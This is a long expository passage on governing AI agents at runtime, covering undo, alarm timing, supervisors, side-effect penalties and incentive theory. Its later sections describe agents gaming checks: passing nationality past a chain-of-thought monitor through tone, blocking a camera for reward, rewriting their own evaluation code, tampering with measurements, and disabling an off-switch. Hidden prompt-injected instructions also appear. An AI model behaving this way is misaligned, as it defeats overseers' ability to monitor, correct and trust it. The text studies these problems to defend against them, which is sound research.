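*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states formally that returning from the present state σ to a saved state σ₀ requires an inverse *o*⁻¹ for every operation *o* that the system has carried out on outside systems since σ₀ was saved. The paper proposes that a policy that permits an action should also specify how to reverse it. It acknowledges that existing software falls furthest short of the design in its ability to undo actions. One difficulty is that reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with other agents working at the same time.

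*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, likewise found that undo was the rarest capability in the systems it covered. It distinguishes correcting a fact in an agent's memory, reversing a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last matters most and is the rarest. The survey attributes the problem to poor record-keeping. If an agent doesn't record which stored facts each decision relied on, and one of those facts turns out to be false, nobody can tell which decisions to repair.

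Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ask how much of what agents do is reversible in the first place. They set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever has to restore it can do so without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They then sort tool calls into five classes. R0 covers calls that only read, R1 covers changes that can be undone exactly, and R2 covers changes that can be undone except for a limited difference that the user accepts. Destructive actions inside a closed system go into R3 by default. R4 covers disclosures to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise.

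Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 software servers, of which 333 only read data. More than half of the other 203 tools (115) were in R4, the least reversible class, and only 31 were in R1.

These labels are drafts, and the counts don't show how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, he agreed with only 75 of 148 labels. He rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse and 6 as easier. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, but he put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might see the change and who could restore the earlier state. The review was not independent, but it suggests that exact undo may be even rarer than the draft labels indicate.

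### Effects that undo cannot reach

Disclosed data is the clearest case, because restoring a file from a backup doesn't erase what an outsider has learned from it. Patil and colleagues gave deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but deletion doesn't restore the earlier state under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions once an outsider has read the message.

A disclosure can't be undone, so it needs to be checked in advance. Once an agent has read any data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any later call that could send data out into R4, which requires approval, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when the software would have requested approval. It would have done so before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or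 writes would have caught 18.

Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The software made 11 additional catches with only nine more requests on these runs, but all 11 came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that other people did afterwards. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then had someone else edit it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. A program that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict for someone to resolve when they overlapped.

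Deleting a table that the agent had created could also erase a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so consequence monitoring that compared the two states would register a perfect recovery and miss the lost work.

Some actions also have effects outside the system the overseer controls. A message to another company's software may start a process there, and cancelling an order doesn't compensate a supplier who has already turned away another customer. Even if a company can refund a payment that the agent took by mistake, the customer may already have missed the rent. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as separate from severity because an action can do serious harm even when it can be compensated for.

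### When slow harm leaves enough time

Slow harm gives an overseer more time only if the first usable sign comes early. At 0.2 °C a minute, the server room takes 65 minutes to warm from 22 °C to 35 °C, which leaves ample time for a 27-minute response. If the thermometer reported only once an hour, the response could take 82 minutes. At the same rate of warming, the latest alarm level would then be 18.6 °C, which is below the starting temperature, so no alarm would work.

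Undo can have a deadline too. Patil and colleagues note that a sender can't recall an email after a certain time, and backups don't last forever. An overseer who relies on undo therefore needs

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo ≤ time for which undo remains possible

Suppose the purchasing agent's supplier accepts cancellations for 14 days. An accountant who reviews spending once a month would find many of the bad orders too late to cancel them. At 30 orders a day, the cumulative-sum test that needs 142 orders to detect a $5 overcharge would take about five days. The overseer would then have about nine days to decide what to do and cancel the first of those orders.

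Even before the deadline, waiting makes a mistake harder to undo. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback is late, further changes build on the mistake. A wrong price in a catalogue is easy to correct after a minute. After a month, invoices, tax records and a budget may be based on it, and correcting the price won't fix those.

A slow build-up can also end in a sudden act. An agent might collect permissions over several months and then use them to delete a company's records in a minute. The overseer could notice the growing permissions and withdraw them at any point in those months. An alarm triggered only by missing records would leave almost no time to respond, so the overseer would need an alarm on the permissions.

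## How much freedom each kind of check leaves the agent

An overseer who has time to act on a late alarm can let the agent do more before the alarm goes off. Permissiveness measures this freedom as the share of harmless plans that a safeguard allows:

permissiveness = harmless plans allowed ÷ all harmless plans

### Two rules for the server room

The rule "never switch off more than one chiller" forbids the agent from switching off two chillers for 20 minutes, but the rule "keep the room below 29.6 °C" allows it. The room warms from 22 °C to 26 °C in that time, and could reach 28.4 °C before the restarted chillers stop the rise. The 29.6 °C limit is the highest alarm level that still leaves the technician enough time.

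To compare the rules numerically, suppose that the agent can switch off one or two chillers for 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 minutes, and that two running chillers can keep the room at 22 °C.

| Plan | Highest temperature | Harmless? | Chiller rule | Temperature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chiller off for 10 to 60 minutes (six plans) | 22 °C | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Two off for 10 or 20 minutes | 26.4 or 28.4 °C | Yes | Forbids | Allows |
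| Two off for 30, 40 or 50 minutes | 30.4 to 34.4 °C | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| Two off for 60 minutes | 36.4 °C | No | Forbids | Forbids |

Eleven of the twelve plans are harmless. The chiller rule allows six of these (55%), and the temperature rule allows eight (73%). Both rules stop the harmful plan.

These percentages depend on which plans the overseer counts. If the agent rarely has a reason to switch off two chillers, the stricter rule hardly limits it in practice. Permissiveness alone is also not enough to judge a rule by, since having no safeguard would score 100%.

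The temperature rule allows more harmless plans than the chiller rule and also forbids more harmful ones. Under the chiller rule, the agent could leave all three chillers running and still overheat the room by raising their target temperature, closing an air vent or moving heavy computing jobs there. Someone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of each of these. The temperature rule covers all of them, including the ones nobody thought of, as long as the room warms slowly enough for the overseer to respond. But it doesn't cover harm that leaves the temperature unchanged, such as wear from constant restarts.

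### The most permissive safe supervisor

An overseer can also list only the bad states and let a program work out which actions to refuse. Control engineers have done this since the 1980s. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the method to language-model agents.

One approach represents the agent's situation with a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold marks. A mark might stand for an approval or one unit of a budget. A tool call can go ahead only if the right places hold the marks it needs, and the call can use up those marks. One approval then permits only one deployment, whereas an agent could keep reusing a stored note that reads "approved".

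The program that permits or refuses tool calls is the supervisor. It can't refuse outside events, such as a failed test, a manager's decision or a technical incident. Before the agent starts, software calculates which states are acceptable:

1. List every state that the system can reach, and delete the forbidden ones.
2. Delete every state from which an outside event could lead to a deleted state.
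3. Delete every state from which the run can no longer finish without passing through a deleted state. Giving up or handing the task to a person counts as finishing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

While the agent works, the supervisor allows a tool call only if it leads to one of the remaining states. These states resemble the recoverable set, except that the run must also be able to finish from each of them. Gu and Zhu adapt a standard proof that this supervisor is maximally permissive. This means that any other supervisor that prevents the forbidden states and always leaves a way to finish must refuse at least as much in every state it lets the agent reach.

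One example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks for approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and a state is forbidden if a new version has gone live during a freeze.

In one design, a rollout completes by itself once the agent starts it. An incident could happen before it completes, so step 2 deletes every state with a rollout under way. The supervisor then has to refuse every rollout, so the agent can never release anything.

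In another design, the rollout stops at a staging area, and the agent must make a separate call to publish the new version. The supervisor can now let the rollout start and refuse publication if a freeze begins. The calculation deletes only the two forbidden states out of the 32 that the system can reach. How much freedom a safe agent can have therefore depends on the environment as well as the rules.

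The guarantee holds only if the net tracks every relevant fact and the agent can't bypass the supervisor. It also covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu point out that a permitted call could still deliver a patch with a backdoor.

### When a stricter supervisor gets in the way less

A permissive supervisor can still slow an agent down. When the supervisor refuses an action, a language-model agent may propose a different one or repeat the same one, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu call this overhead intrusiveness.

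Suppose an agent can finish its task directly or make a detour. The detour is safe, but it gives the agent an opportunity to propose a forbidden action. The agent proposes the detour with probability *a* and the direct route otherwise. Once on the detour, it proposes the forbidden action with probability *b*, and otherwise goes on to finish. The most permissive supervisor allows the detour and refuses the forbidden action each time. A stricter one refuses the detour. The average numbers of refusals are

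most permissive supervisor: *a* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*)

stricter supervisor: *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the most permissive supervisor refuses 49.5 proposals on average and the stricter one refuses 1. An agent might repeat a forbidden request this often if an attacker has hidden an instruction in something it reads. As *b* approaches 1, the most permissive supervisor can become worse than the stricter one without limit.

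Gu and Zhu therefore refine the most permissive supervisor, using an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action. The refined supervisor also refuses a safe action if allowing it would lead to more intrusion, on average, than refusing it. If several supervisors are equally unintrusive, Gu and Zhu choose the one that allows the most.

In the release example, the agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose a hidden instruction sometimes makes the agent ask to deploy after the tests but before the scan. The supervisor always refuses, because nobody has approved the release, but each request wastes a call. If *h* is the probability of such a request, the agent needs 1 ÷ (1 − *h*) proposals on average to get from the tests to the scan.

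The supervisor could refuse the tests until the scan has run. At the start, the agent proposes the scan 42.5% of the time, so the supervisor would wait 1 ÷ 0.425, or about 2.4 further proposals, for the scan. The agent then proposes the tests 85% of the time, which takes another 1.2 proposals. Putting the scan first therefore saves calls if

1 ÷ (1 − *h*) > 1 ÷ 0.425 + 1 ÷ 0.85

This is true when *h* is above 43/60, or about 72%. At *h* = 90%, the premature requests add 4.4 refusals on average under the most permissive supervisor. When the scan comes first, the agent makes no premature requests, but enforcing the order adds 1.2 refusals.

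The refinement only takes permissions away, so it can't make the supervisor unsafe. But a bad estimate can make the supervisor much more intrusive. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, the agent needs an average of 100 calls instead of 2. They assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next, although they acknowledge a real agent may adapt or give up. Ray's experiments with blocked agents suggest these reactions matter.

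Gu and Zhu tested the basic permission check in simulated runs, some with hidden instructions to deploy at once. The check prevented every unauthorised deployment and still allowed every task to be completed. It also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. But the proposals came from a script that always continued after a refusal.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes software that builds a safeguard, called a shield, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A shield can offer the agent only safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the server room, the first kind would remove the command to switch off a third chiller from the agent's options. The second would accept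 the command but leave the chiller running, and an agent that didn't notice might plan as though the chiller were off.

In all the experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as agents without them, and in most cases learned better. A more restrictive safeguard therefore doesn't always make an agent less capable, presumably because it keeps the agent from wasting time on actions that would have ended badly. The main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

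*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically for gridworlds, which are small simulated environments divided into squares. In one, the agent must cross slippery ground without falling into lava. Software calculates the shield once, before training, and an adjustable threshold makes it stricter or looser. In another, the agent must avoid an adversary, and the shield guards against the worst moves the adversary could make. The agent can then concentrate on its task instead of having to get caught to learn how to escape, but such a shield may also forbid moves that would be safe against a less determined adversary.

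### Putting a price on side effects

Designers can also discourage harmful changes without forbidding them, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the advantage with two examples. An agent that crosses a room should walk round a vase, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase and make the omelette impossible. With a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough:

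total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline)

The number β determines how much the difference matters. The designer also has to choose the baseline, and some choices have strange results:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
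- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it may undo its own good work. After earning a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, it puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing at the latest step only, both problems disappear.

Relative reachability measures the difference by how many options the agent has lost. Let *R*(*y*, *x*) be how easily the agent can get from state *y* to state *x*, where 1 means that it is already there and 0 means that it can never get there. The penalty is the average over all states *x* of

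max(0, *R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(current state, *x*))

Suppose a room contains two vases and the agent could break either, so there are four possible combinations of broken and intact vases. If the agent breaks one, it can no longer reach two of the four, and the penalty is 0.5 if the number of steps doesn't matter. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

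### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an agent's options by how well it could pursue other goals. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

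penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over all *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale(*s*) = sum over all *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

adjusted reward = main reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

For example, suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals and could collect 10 points for each if it did nothing now. If it breaks a vase, it could collect only 4 for the first goal but still 10 for the second. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the value that Turner and colleagues normally used, the agent loses about 0.2 points (0.67 × 6/20).

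The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their experiment. They suggest this works because goals are connected. Damaged equipment, for instance, gets in the way of almost anything someone might want to do in a factory.

The method was tested in five gridworlds. In each one, the agent had to avoid a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

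| Agent | Tests passed | Failed on |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
| Full attainable utility preservation | 5 | None |
| The same, compared with the starting state | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| The same, compared with never having acted | 4 | Vase |
| The same, penalising losses only | 4 | Off-switch |
| The same, without simulating later steps | 4 | Off-switch |

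The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues tested an early version with a different baseline. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and measure.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off-switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent go on pursuing its goals, which it couldn't do if it did nothing and was shut down. Because this is a gain, a penalty for losses alone wouldn't apply to disabling the switch.

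It also shows why the agent needs to look ahead. The shutdown happens two steps later, so a comparison after only one step shows almost no difference. Slow variables such as the server room's temperature cause the same problem. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after the action. Krakovna and colleagues note that a comparison at one later moment still misses anything that happens after it, so they compare all future steps instead.

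However, these penalties also discourage changes that people want, because neither formula distinguishes a wanted change from an accident. The reward for the task therefore has to outweigh the penalty every time. Turner and colleagues' method also counts gains in what the agent can do, so it could even penalise a server-room agent for repairing a broken chiller.

If λ is too high, the agent stops working. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the adjusted reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on how often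 undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### When an extra signal improves a contract

Economists have studied how much a principal, who delegates a task, should observe about the agent who carries it out. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models an agent who decides how hard to work and a principal who sees only the result, which also depends on luck. The agent dislikes both effort and risk. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work hard, but pay that depends on the result penalizes the agent for bad luck.

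In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the principal could see his effort, the best contract would pay him a fixed 1/4 for choosing an effort level of 1. If the principal can see only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays him 1/16 if it fails immediately and more the longer it runs. He then chooses an effort level of 1/2, and the measure of the two parties' joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

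An additional signal can recover some of this loss, even if it is unreliable. Holmstrom shows that it helps when it carries information about the agent's action that the result doesn't already give. A signal *y* adds nothing if, once the principal knows the result *x*, the probability of seeing *y* doesn't depend on the action *a*:

P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*)

The signal can be something other than a record of what the agent did. For example, the weather outside could help the overseer judge how much the agent was to blame for a server room being warm one afternoon.

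This result depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring the actions of an agent who is indifferent to risk, because a contract based on the outcome already solves the problem. An AI agent receives no wage, and we have no obvious reason to assume that it dislikes effort or risk as a repairman does. The closest equivalent to a contract is the reward it receives in training. Holmstrom's theory is therefore useful for deciding which signals should affect that reward, but not for estimating the value of blocking a dangerous action.

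### When watching actions makes an agent conform

More information can also hurt the principal. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert who wants to appear able and whose pay can't depend on what the principal observes. The principal sees whether the expert's decision turned out to be right, and may also see the decision itself.

To make Prat's numerical example concrete, suppose an expert has to predict whether a machine will fail, and the machine has a 50% chance of failing. Half of experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which kind they are. A good expert's evidence always points to a failure when one is coming, but is no better than a coin toss when none is. A bad expert's evidence is no better than a coin toss in either case.

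If the principal sees only whether the prediction was right, experts do best by following their evidence. The principal's belief that the expert is good rises from 1/2 to 3/5 after a correct prediction and falls to 1/3 after a wrong one. The prediction is right 5/8 of the time.

Now suppose the principal also sees the prediction. If the principal expects experts to follow their evidence, the probability that the expert is good becomes:

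| Prediction | The machine fails | It doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| No failure | 0 | 1/2 |

Predicting a failure never makes the expert look worse than predicting none, and sometimes it makes the expert look much better. An expert whose evidence points to no failure therefore does better to predict one anyway, so the principal can't count on honest predictions. At best, the expert always makes the same prediction, which is right only half the time and tells the principal nothing about the expert's ability.

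This happens only when one kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If good experts also recognised, at least three quarters of the time, a machine that wasn't going to fail, they would follow their evidence even when the principal saw their predictions. Watching them would then help the principal, who could judge their ability more accurately.

Prat also shows that observing decisions is safer when the principal is more likely to observe their consequences, because the fear of being wrong discourages conformity. This suggests keeping a decision secret until its results are known. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision before the government has carried it out. Prat cites a finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. This fits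 the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that observing consequences can also make the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert judged by results may choose whatever is most likely to be right. If a machine has a 10% chance of failing, predicting no failure will usually be correct, but a repair may still be worthwhile if a failure would be disastrous.

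### Which of Prat's assumptions hold for AI agents

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| The agent has useful information that the principal lacks | Often, although the overseer may be able to read the same files |
| The agent wants to appear able | Not necessarily, but training can reward it for appearing able |
| The agent doesn't know how able it is | Uncertain, and it may vary with the task |
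| Rewards can't depend on what the principal observes | No, because developers can reward actions or results in training |
| The principal can commit to ignoring actions | Partly, because developers can leave actions out of the reward |
| The principal learns of an action only after it happens | No, because an action check can stop it first |
| Both kinds of mistake are equally costly | Rarely |

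The agent's wish to appear competent matters most, because without it the agent has no reason to conform. An AI agent has no career, but training can have a similar effect. If graders give high marks to actions that look like those of a skilled operator, the agent may learn to choose such actions even when its own information favours an unusual one. A server-room agent might then keep all three chillers running on a cold night because graders expect a careful operator to do so. Similarly, if graders also mark the agent's reasoning, it may learn to write what they expect.

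Unlike Prat's principal, developers can use action checks to block dangerous commands while basing the agent's rewards on results alone. This avoids most of the pressure to conform, and when harm would be irreversible, being able to stop an action may matter more than a somewhat better decision. But the separation is hard to maintain. If developers choose which version of an agent to release by counting how often its actions set off alarms, they will favour versions that behave as the monitor expects, even if alarms never affected rewards.

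## What happens when the agent can influence the evidence

Suppose developers reward the server-room agent whenever the thermometer reads below 24 °C. The agent can earn the reward by cooling the room, or by directing cold air at the thermometer while the servers overheat. If the reward depends only on the readings and the electricity bill, training will favour the second method whenever it is cheaper.

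The same problem arises when a signal affects what the agent is allowed to do. If a monitor lets an agent continue only while the evidence looks harmless, the agent can get more done by making the evidence look harmless. Training can teach it to do this without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. An agent that plans ahead may also identify the monitor as an obstacle, even if training never rewarded evasion.

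### Penalising what the agent writes

If training penalises the bad plans that a monitor finds in an agent's chain of thought, the agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up such plans or by no longer writing them down. The second possibility is one reason Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, call chain-of-thought monitoring fragile.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor of this kind at Google DeepMind. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan using only the rewritten text. A second model read the rewritten text and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

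After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent got almost no penalties but scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's decisions changed and its score fell sharply. The rewritten text still conveyed the forbidden information through its tone. In one case, the agent described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's, although the applications were otherwise identical.

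An accident in the research suggests that the penalty didn't teach the agent to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it, and still passed it on through the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that an agent rewarded for results can learn to get forbidden information past a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused this.

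The pressure on reasoning can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers may use a monitor only to find tasks on which agents can cheat, which they then fix. Over many rounds of training, the cheating that survives will be the kind the monitor doesn't notice.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many training techniques to keep reasoning readable but have tested few of them. These techniques may also make training less efficient or the model less capable, a drawback sometimes called a monitorability tax.

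### The diamond and the camera

An overseer who measures effects has a similar problem, because an agent may be able to change a measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

The system has a predictor, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge whether each forecast looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good forecasts. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that stops a thief would look as good on camera as one that lets the thief take the diamond but puts a fake in its place or makes the camera show an old picture.

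However, the predictor can't forecast the picture correctly unless it in some sense represents what has happened to the diamond or the camera. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report such latent knowledge, meaning facts that the model represents but the overseer can't see.

They first consider adding a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

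- The direct translator looks up what the predictor believes about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. They disagree when the system has made the camera show something false, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the other reporter.

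Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a theorem. They call an answer *y* honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it has observed:

P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations), for every other possible answer *ŷ*

Here P stands for the agent's own beliefs, which could be wrong, so an honest answer may be false. But if the agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers will also be true. This suggests that developers could train an agent to be honest by rewarding true answers.

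Developers can reward only what their evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will learn to predict the evaluator's opinion. An agent can also learn to do this when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of simple programs as working or broken. An agent might learn to recognise working programs, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both methods fit the labels, and they give different answers only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

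The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no method can guarantee an honest agent if it evaluates agents only by their behaviour and does not favour any among those that behave equally well in training. A particular agent may still be honest, and the theorem does not cover methods that favour honest agents by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, although an advanced AI system may use concepts that people don't have.

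### Testing whether tampering can be detected

Measurement tampering means making a sensor or log show a good result without bringing that result about. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built some of the first tests for it in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They gave a language model descriptions of events, each with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome had occurred.

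Each dataset had a trusted part, in which the events were simple and the measurements always correct, and an untrusted part. Some of the untrusted examples were fake positives, in which every measurement indicated that the outcome had occurred when it had not. A detector had to distinguish these from real positives without seeing any correct labels for the untrusted part. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

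| Dataset | Outcome to check | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in a simulated vault? | Shine, hardness and description of the contents |
| Stories | Did an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Signs left by edits that the condition triggers |
| Programs | Is a program correct? | Results of five to ten tests |

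The most successful technique on the stories and the text properties relied on failed tampering, which leaves the measurements inconsistent. For example, if a vault's contents are as hard as a diamond but not as shiny, something has probably gone wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and used it to rate the cases where all the measurements were good. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the model.

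Several techniques clearly beat simple baselines on the diamonds and the stories, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained with the correct labels. The gains were smaller on the text properties, and no technique beat the baselines on the programs. Roger and colleagues note that these last two datasets contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence behind, but they couldn't tell whether this explained the weaker results.

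These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even by 2023 standards, most of the tampering came from templates or from stories written by GPT-4, and no agent was trying to evade the detectors. Agents have since tampered with evidence without researchers setting it up. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites documented cases in which agents changed the code that evaluated them so that it reported success no matter how badly they did.

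*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) belongs to a related line of work that also starts from a trusted set of normal cases. It estimates whether a new output depends on the same model parameters as the trusted cases do. If the output depends on different parameters, the model may have produced it abnormally, even if it looks ordinary. In the vault example, this would mean checking whether the model predicts a picture of a diamond for the usual reason, that a diamond is there.

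### Approving each step in advance

Detection is unnecessary if the agent has no reason to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues try to remove that reason by changing what the agent is rewarded for in training. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step is harmless by itself but sets up an undeserved reward later.

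In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

Under MONA, it maximises

reward now + approval of this step

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer understands how each step helps.

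In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was first rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, regardless of how thorough they were. It was then rewarded for the share of the tests its program passed. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total of 2 points and thorough tests to 1.6, so the model has an incentive to write easy tests. MONA doesn't count the program's later reward toward the test-writing step, which earns 1 point either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

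As this predicts, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. This result held across ten repetitions of each method. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it left too little room for improvement.

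On the loan applications, the MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its decisions.

A third experiment was a simple version of the diamond problem. An agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then collect a reward for each box it pushed in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original researchers' published data. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

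Those runs used an ideal overseer, whose approval was calculated from a policy that did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples of which steps to approve. The best version still produced no camera-blocking, but only 11.9% of its runs showed the intended behaviour. Heath trained these agents for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each set-up once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

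#### What approval costs

An agent trained this way won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Similarly, the server-room agent might never learn an unusual cooling schedule that saves a lot of power if the engineers who approve its steps expect the schedule to fail.

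Developers can recover some performance by letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. In the camera experiment, this helped when the approval was unreliable, but when the agent looked too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating. They proposed it in January 2025 for later systems whose strategies nobody can evaluate. Given the documented cases of agents rewriting their own evaluations, the point at which MONA becomes worthwhile now seems closer than it did then.

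MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, and the agent still benefits from making a step look better to the overseer than it is. This is the pressure to conform that Prat describes, and developers who use MONA accept it in return for less pressure to manipulate later results. They therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. For example, "switch off chiller 2" is easier to judge than "run the cooling overnight", which could involve many different actions.

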